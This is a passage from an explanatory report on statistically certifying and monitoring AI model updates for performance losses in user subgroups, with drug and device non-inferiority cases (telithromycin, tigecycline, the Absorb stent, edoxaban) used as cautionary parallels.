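Dubey and Huo count every attempt against the budget, including discarded ones. The developer could renew the budget each year to make later updates easier to certify, but the stated error rate would then apply to each year separately.

### Monitoring after release

A model can start to serve a group worse without any update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists causes including changes in prompts, in users and in the documents that a system searches. The developer therefore needs to keep grading the model's answers to a sample of each group's requests after release.

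Checking the results repeatedly creates the same problem as testing many updates. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten checks at the 5% level raised the false alarm rate to 21%, and testing at 0.5% each time reduced it to 3%. Splitting the error rate like this requires a fixed number of checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that if the checks never end, an ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm even when the model is stable.

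*Who Drifted* (2026) evaluated the common practice of comparing recent results with a baseline and repeating a 5% test after every observation. On two datasets, this raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs where nothing had changed. Some of its apparent successes were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

Betting tests, like the one for adaptive audits, avoid this problem because they let the developer check as often as it likes. Suppose Welsh speakers' success rate was 80% at release, and the developer wants an alarm if it falls below 78%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate is now 73%. If the rate is still at least 78%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

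With 20 groups, the developer can keep the chance of any false alarm at 2.5% by raising each group's threshold to 800. If the rate for Welsh speakers really has fallen to 73%, the stake takes about 960 graded requests to reach 800, compared with 530 to reach 40. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which applies similar tests to users' reports of harm, also finds that correcting for many groups delays alarms only modestly. Reports are cheaper than grading, but a group may send few because its members don't know how to complain.

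Another approach combines the evidence from all groups into one alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) uses both the average and the product of the groups' stakes. The average responds quickly when one group does much worse, while the product responds quickly when many groups do slightly worse. The combined alarm can detect a problem sooner than separate tests, but the developer then has to find out which groups are affected.

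Dubey and Huo tested a betting monitor on a system that returns a set of possible answers to each question. They replayed a small language model's results on MMLU-Pro and switched to questions from a single subject after the first 500. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate audit had found the switch harmful. It never went off in the 222 runs where the switch was harmless or there was no switch. Every question in this test had a known correct answer, whereas an assistant's developer would have to pay for grading.

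*KAISEN* (2026) tracks the gap in a clinical AI model's performance between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes. It uses CUSUM, a method that adds up how far recent results exceed their normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The study reports both the delay before a real change is detected and the average time between false alarms. Both figures are needed because a monitor could avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, or avoid delay by always raising one.

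Overall results can mislead when the mix of users changes. In simulations from *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a slight rise in the share of patients aged 80 and over made the software's overall sensitivity drop rapidly. Unlike an alarm based on overall sensitivity, tracking each age group separately would show whether the software had become worse for anyone or was being used on more patients for whom it had always worked badly.

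Slow declines in small groups are the hardest to catch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes detecting them with limited data as an open problem. If only 100 Welsh requests a month are graded, the 960 in the example would take almost ten months to collect, and detecting a smaller loss would take longer. These monitors test for harm, so the absence of an alarm does not certify that a group is safe.

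The monitor needs a fixed baseline for the same reason the certificate needs a fixed reference. If the developer recalculates the normal success rate after each release, each small loss lowers that rate and the alarm never sounds. Dubey and Huo's monitor avoids one form of this problem by carrying its stake over from one version to the next, so an update does not erase the evidence gathered before it.

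### After an alarm

The developer should first check that the grading has not changed. It can have the automatic grader rescore a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals. Since the answers are fixed, any change in their scores means the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* similarly uses a separate stream of "anchor" observations to tell whether the system or its AI judge has drifted.

If the loss is real, the developer can roll back to an earlier version, but this helps only if an update caused the loss. If the requests or the documents the model searches have changed instead, the old version may do just as badly. The developer can usually tell which happened by running both versions on a sample of recent requests from the affected group. If the harm is severe, it is safer to roll back first and compare the versions afterward.

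A rollback has to restore everything that was set up for the old version, including its prompts and tools, because running the old weights with the new settings could cause errors. Dubey and Huo saw a similar failure when they replaced a model with a weaker one but kept the threshold calibrated for the original. The share of answer sets that omitted the correct answer rose to 15.4%, above the 10% target. Recalibrating on fresh data lowered it to 8.9%.

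Rolling back an update also takes away what other groups gained from it. If the developer can reliably identify the affected group's requests, it can return only that group to the old version. The developer should decide before release how large a loss in one group will trigger a rollback and who can order it, since a team that has just launched an update may be slow to withdraw it for a small group.

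## When non-inferiority claims misled drug and device regulators

Nobody has yet certified a real model update by this procedure, so the best evidence of how such claims go wrong comes from medicine. In *New Drug Approval* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported how much the FDA relied on non-inferiority trials. It examined 175 applications for new kinds of drug submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2009, of which 43 included at least one non-inferiority trial. The FDA approved 18 of the 43 based mainly on those trials and 11 based on other evidence, such as a trial against placebo. It did not approve the other 14.

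Most of the margins in the 18 approvals were between 5 and 20 percentage points, and the most common was 10. Four approvals relied on a single main trial, and twelve relied at least partly on a laboratory measure, such as blood sugar, rather than on how patients felt or whether they survived.

The GAO also looked for bio-creep, the gradual decline in effectiveness that can result when each new drug is compared with the last, and found no evidence of it. FDA officials said that later trials would usually keep the same comparison drug. This is only partly reassuring, because the FDA had approved some of the comparison drugs based on trials against other drugs, and the GAO acknowledges that without placebo groups nobody can tell whether bio-creep has occurred. The GAO also did not assess whether the FDA had been right to accept the margins.

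By 2010, the FDA had become stricter. In its guidance on anti-infective drugs before 2001, it did not ask companies to justify their margins scientifically, but in 2010 it explained how to do so in draft guidance on non-inferiority trials. It had also issued nine guidance documents warning that such trials might not be able to show that a drug works for certain conditions, including sinusitis and ear infections. But David Shlaes, the critic of 10-point antibiotic margins, wrote in *Markey and Grassley as Brutus* (2010) that the FDA's antibiotic policy had taken a "spectacular" nosedive, and that the GAO's report added nothing new to the agency's guidance.

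The lawmakers who requested the report had named the antibiotic telithromycin, according to The Pink Sheet's *GAO to report on non-inferiority trials*. But the company had applied for approval before 2002, so the drug fell outside the GAO's sample.

### Telithromycin

The FDA approved telithromycin (Ketek) in 2004 for sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, and mild to moderate pneumonia caught outside a hospital. The claim was that it worked about as well as existing antibiotics. Antibiotic trials of the period commonly used non-inferiority margins of 10 or 15 percentage points.

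Such margins are dangerous because many people with sinusitis or a bronchitis flare-up recover without treatment. Suppose 70% of patients recover on their own and 75% recover with the existing antibiotic. A new drug that does nothing would then be only 5 points worse than the antibiotic. In a trial with 600 patients in each arm, it would pass about half the time at a 10-point margin and about 97% of the time at a 15-point margin. Both margins exceed the existing drug's 5-point benefit over placebo (M1).

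In a 2007 article excerpted in *The FDA and Ketek*, former FDA physician David Ross wrote that FDA workshops and advisory meetings had concluded by 2004 that non-inferiority trials could not be justified for these illnesses, because there was no evidence that antibiotics had a substantial effect on them. The FDA nevertheless approved telithromycin based entirely on non-inferiority trials.

Reports of liver damage followed, with 53 cases linked to the drug by the end of 2006, according to an extract from Ross's article in *Former FDA Physician David Ross Criticizes Agency’s Handling Of Ketek Case*. On February 12, 2007, the FDA withdrew its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis but kept it for pneumonia. Under the new label, people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, were also not to take the drug, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)*.

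The GAO attributes the withdrawal to safety concerns, while Ross stresses that telithromycin's benefit in these two conditions had never been demonstrated. Both reasons mattered, and MDedge's *FDA Scraps Two Ketek Indications* reports that John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the balance of benefits and risks no longer supported the drug's use in "generally nonserious and often self-limited illnesses". A small risk of liver failure may be worth taking to treat pneumonia, but not to treat an illness that would probably clear up anyway. The withdrawal did not establish that the drug was useless for sinusitis. The approval had other problems, including unreliable data from a safety study, so non-inferiority testing was only partly to blame.

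A placebo group would have exposed the gap. Placebo trials can be ethical for illnesses that usually clear up on their own, provided that patients who get worse receive treatment. By the time of the withdrawal, the FDA's advisers had already turned against the old approach. BioWorld reports that a panel rejected another antibiotic, Factive, for sinusitis. The FDA had approved Factive for bronchitis flare-ups in 2003 on non-inferiority evidence.

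### Tigecycline

The FDA approved the antibiotic tigecycline (Tygacil) in 2005 for serious skin and abdominal infections. Its four main trials compared cure rates with those of standard antibiotics, and the GAO lists a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. In the broader of the two patient groups analyzed in each trial, tigecycline's cure rate ranged from 4.7 points lower than the standard treatment's to 2.0 points higher, according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug.

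On September 1, 2010, two days after the GAO released its report, the FDA (2010) warned doctors that patients on tigecycline were more likely to die. The agency had pooled 13 trials, some in infections it had never approved the drug to treat. In the table, a positive difference means more deaths with tigecycline.

| Infection | Deaths, tigecycline | Deaths, other antibiotics | Difference in points (95% interval) |
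|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |
| Abdominal | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.8 (−0.4 to 2.0) |
| Pneumonia caught outside a hospital | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2 (−2.0 to 2.4) |
| Pneumonia caught in a hospital | 14.1% | 12.2% | 1.9 (−2.4 to 6.3) |
| Resistant bacteria | 8.6% | 4.7% | 3.9 (−4.0 to 11.9) |
| Diabetic foot | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.8) |
| All 13 trials | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.2) |

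The overall difference is 0.6 points instead of 1.0 because the FDA weighted the trials before combining them. The combined data showed a statistically significant increase, but testing each type of infection separately would not have detected it, because every interval for a single type includes zero.

The increase might have come from the unapproved uses, so the FDA (2013) repeated the analysis with ten trials that covered only approved uses, which by then included pneumonia caught outside a hospital. Of the patients given tigecycline, 2.5% died, compared with 1.8% of those given other antibiotics. The weighted difference was again 0.6 percentage points (interval 0.0 to 1.2), or about one extra death for every 170 patients. The FDA added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, that doctors should reserve the drug for cases where alternatives are unsuitable. The warning was still on the label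 in March 2025.

The original claim about cure rates may still have been true. Prasad, Sun and colleagues combined 13 trials in 2012 and found that the share of patients not cured was 2.9 percentage points higher with tigecycline, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.2. The drug was therefore significantly worse at curing infections, but the 10-point margin was wide enough for it to count as non-inferior. Cure rates also don't measure how many of the uncured patients died.

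No single trial was large enough to detect the increase in deaths. Each skin trial had about 270 patients per arm. At the rates in the table, that would mean about four deaths with tigecycline and two with the standard treatment. Detecting a rise in mortality from 1.8% to 2.5% with 90% power takes about 9,000 patients per arm.

Regulators could have seen a warning before approval by pooling deaths across trials. Prasad and colleagues pooled the five trials that had finished by early 2005 and found that the death rate rose by 0.7 percentage points (p = 0.06). A reviewer looking for statistically significant harm could have dismissed this increase. But the p-value implies an upper confidence limit of roughly 1.4 points, so the result would not have satisfied a reviewer who required proof that the increase was less than 1 point.

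#### Reviews that disagreed

Reviews of tigecycline reached different conclusions about whether it increased the risk of death. *Efficacy and safety of tigecycline* (Yahav, Lador and colleagues, 2011) combined 15 trials and found that the risk was 29% higher (interval 2% to 64%). Two other reviews from the same year found no significant increase, with odds ratios of 1.47 (interval 0.96 to 2.27) and 1.28 (interval 0.97 to 1.69).

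These two reviews hardly contradict the FDA. Both estimates point toward more deaths, and the first interval includes more than double the odds of death. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) explains in *Tigecycline (Tygacil)* that the reviews covered only 65% and 89% of the patients in the FDA's analysis. Reports of some unpublished trials also listed fewer deaths than the FDA counted for the same trials.

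Other objections to blaming the drug are stronger. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British group that appraised published reviews, called the conclusions of Prasad and colleagues "overly strong". Prasad's team had combined trials with very different comparison drugs and did not appear to have assessed the trials' quality systematically. Pfizer, which sells tigecycline, funded a reanalysis of the skin and abdominal trials, reported in Bassetti (2015), *Clinical response and mortality*. Reviewers judged the cause of each death without knowing which drug the patient had received. In the abdominal trials, infection killed 1.2% of patients on tigecycline and 0.7% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The reanalysis does not suggest that tigecycline caused deaths, but it cannot rule out a modest increase.

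Tigecycline may also be a reasonable choice when other antibiotics no longer work. *Tigecycline Treatment for Carbapenem-Resistant Enterobacteriaceae Infections* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 studies of patients with highly resistant bacteria and found almost no difference in deaths (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.75 to 1.22). This result need not contradict the FDA's, because the patients and the available alternatives were different.

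Doctors could hardly have noticed one extra death among 170 seriously ill patients. The FDA wrote to the company that side-effect reports from doctors and patients would not be enough to assess the signal.

Non-inferiority testing did prevent some harm. The FDA did not approve tigecycline for diabetic foot infections, for which it failed to show non-inferiority, or for hospital-acquired pneumonia. In a trial for pneumonia, it cured 47.9% of the evaluable patients on ventilators, compared with 70.1% for the other treatment.

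### The Absorb stent

A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. Most are metal and stay in place for life. Abbott's Absorb stent was made of a polymer that dissolves over about three years. Doctors hoped it would avoid the problems that a permanent implant can cause later.

The main US trial, ABSORB III, assigned 2,008 patients to Absorb or to Xience, Abbott's standard metal stent. A failure meant death from heart disease, a heart attack caused by the treated artery, or another procedure at the same spot. After one year, 7.8% of Absorb patients and 6.1% of Xience patients had a failure. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.9. The top of that interval was below the non-inferiority margin of 4.5 points, so Absorb passed, and the FDA approved it in July 2016.

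In March 2017, the FDA wrote to doctors about the two-year results. Failures had reached 11.0% with Absorb and 7.9% with Xience, and blood clots had formed in 1.9% of Absorb stents and 0.8% of Xience stents. These rates give a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points for the difference in failures. Absorb was now significantly worse, and the upper limit exceeded the original margin. Abbott stopped selling Absorb later that year, citing low sales.

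The one-year claim was probably correct, but it covered only the first third of the time the device takes to dissolve. The benefits were expected after that, and some of the harms could also appear then. Withholding full approval until patients had passed the three-year point would have exposed the problem, but it would also have meant a long delay if the device had turned out well. The excess risk seemed to fade once the stent had dissolved, since in ABSORB III there was no further excess of clots between the third and fifth years.

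The margin of 4.5 percentage points was also generous, because an increase that large would raise the metal stent's 6.1% failure rate by almost three quarters. The one-year results already contained a warning, because failures and clots were more common when doctors had placed Absorb in very small arteries.

### Edoxaban

Edoxaban prevents blood clots in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48 trial compared it with warfarin, the older standard drug, in 21,105 patients. At the dose that the FDA later approved, 1.18% of patients a year had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 1.50% on warfarin. The ratio was 0.79, and its upper confidence limit of 0.99 was well below the non-inferiority margin of 1.38.

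The kidneys remove about half of edoxaban, so people whose kidneys work very well have less of the drug in their blood. The FDA measured kidney function by creatinine clearance, the volume of blood the kidneys clear of a waste product each minute. Among patients with a clearance above 95 ml per minute, ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) were about twice as common with edoxaban as with warfarin. When the FDA approved edoxaban in January 2015, it therefore added a boxed warning that these patients should use another anticoagulant.

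The regulator found the problem before approval because it examined the subgroup. A less suitable division of patients could have hidden it. The trial's investigators had planned to split patients at a clearance of 50, and the ratio for strokes and clots was 0.87 on both sides of that cutoff. For patients with a clearance above 95, the ratio was 1.36 (interval 0.88 to 2.10) in an analysis of everyone assigned to the two drugs.

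That interval includes 1, and the cutoff of 95 was not part of the original plan, so chance could explain some of the difference. Edoxaban also caused less serious bleeding than warfarin. European regulators chose a milder response, advising doctors to weigh the risks of clotting and bleeding before giving the drug to such patients. The group would still have failed subgroup certification, even without proof of harm, because the interval's upper limit of 2.10 is far above the margin of 1.38.

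### When the claim was true

A non-inferiority claim is false if the true loss, for the outcome and patients tested, exceeds the margin. A lower error rate or better measurement makes false claims less likely.

None of the four cases is clearly of this kind. The comparisons may all have been correct, but people relied on them to answer a different question:

| Case | What the trials compared | What they left open | A similar gap in a model update |
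|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin | Cure rates of two antibiotics | Whether either was better than no treatment | Both versions score the same on tasks where neither helps the user |
| Tigecycline | Cure rates | Deaths | The success rate holds steady while dangerous advice becomes more common |
| Absorb | Failures in the first year | Failures in later years | Students finish as many exercises but do worse in an exam months later |
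| Edoxaban | Strokes and clots in all patients | Strokes in patients with high kidney function | The average holds steady while one language group loses |

Larger trials that measured the same outcomes over the same period in the same mix of patients would have made these claims more certain without answering the other questions. A developer with money for more testing should therefore consider adding an outcome or a group before doubling the number of tasks.

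These four cases cannot show how often non-inferiority claims mislead, because they are well known for having gone wrong. Only tigecycline is among the GAO's 18 approvals, since telithromycin came earlier, edoxaban came later, and Absorb is a device. Several others of the 18 are still in use, such as the antibiotic daptomycin, the antifungal micafungin and the anti-nausea drug palonosetron. But the gout drug febuxostat, whose approval trials tested whether it lowered uric acid, received a boxed warning in 2019 about deaths from heart disease. The absence of a scandal is also weak evidence that a drug is as good as its predecessor, since the FDA found tigecycline's extra deaths only by combining many trials.

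### What carries over to model updates

A developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same stored requests, whereas doctors cannot treat a pneumonia patient with one drug, return the patient to the same condition and try the other. This makes rare harms much easier to study in models. Suppose the rate of a serious failure rises from 1.8% to 2.5% of tasks, the same change as in deaths with tigecycline. If one version fails and the other succeeds on 1.5% of tasks, the developer needs only about 3,200 tasks for a 90% chance of detecting the increase, while a drug trial would need about 18,000 patients. The developer can also grade stored replies later for a harm that nobody had thought of, but drug researchers can do this only if someone recorded the right information at the time.

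A developer can also withdraw an update faster than a doctor can reverse a treatment. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but patients with an Absorb stent still had it in their arteries after Abbott stopped selling the device. This is a good reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence about harms that a rollback can end. It does not apply to harms that have already happened, such as an injury to someone who followed dangerous advice.

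Drug regulators have an easier task in one respect, because a drug stays the same. Tigecycline has not changed since 2005, so each new trial adds to what doctors know about it. A model version may last only a few months, and the developer may replace it before evidence of a slow harm arrives. The next version may have the same fault. One remedy is to keep a small random share of users on an older version for longer and compare their results with everyone else's. Those users should be volunteers, because they would miss any improvements in the meantime.

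The FDA could also combine the tigecycline trials because it had the death counts, including some that published reports had left out or understated. No regulator holds similar records for ordinary model updates. To learn about rare harms from a series of evaluations, developers need to record the number of serious failures in each one, including evaluations of candidates they never released.

The tigecycline table also suggests adding a test for dangerous advice across all groups combined to the certificate. In the running example, suppose each version gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations, and never in the same ones. With 5,100 conversations from one group, the candidate has a 90% chance of passing only if the margin is at least 0.2 percentage points, which would allow the rate to triple. With all 102,000 conversations from the 20 groups, the margin could be about 0.045 points.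 The developer can require the candidate to pass both the combined test and the 20 separate ones without using a stricter error rate for any of them.
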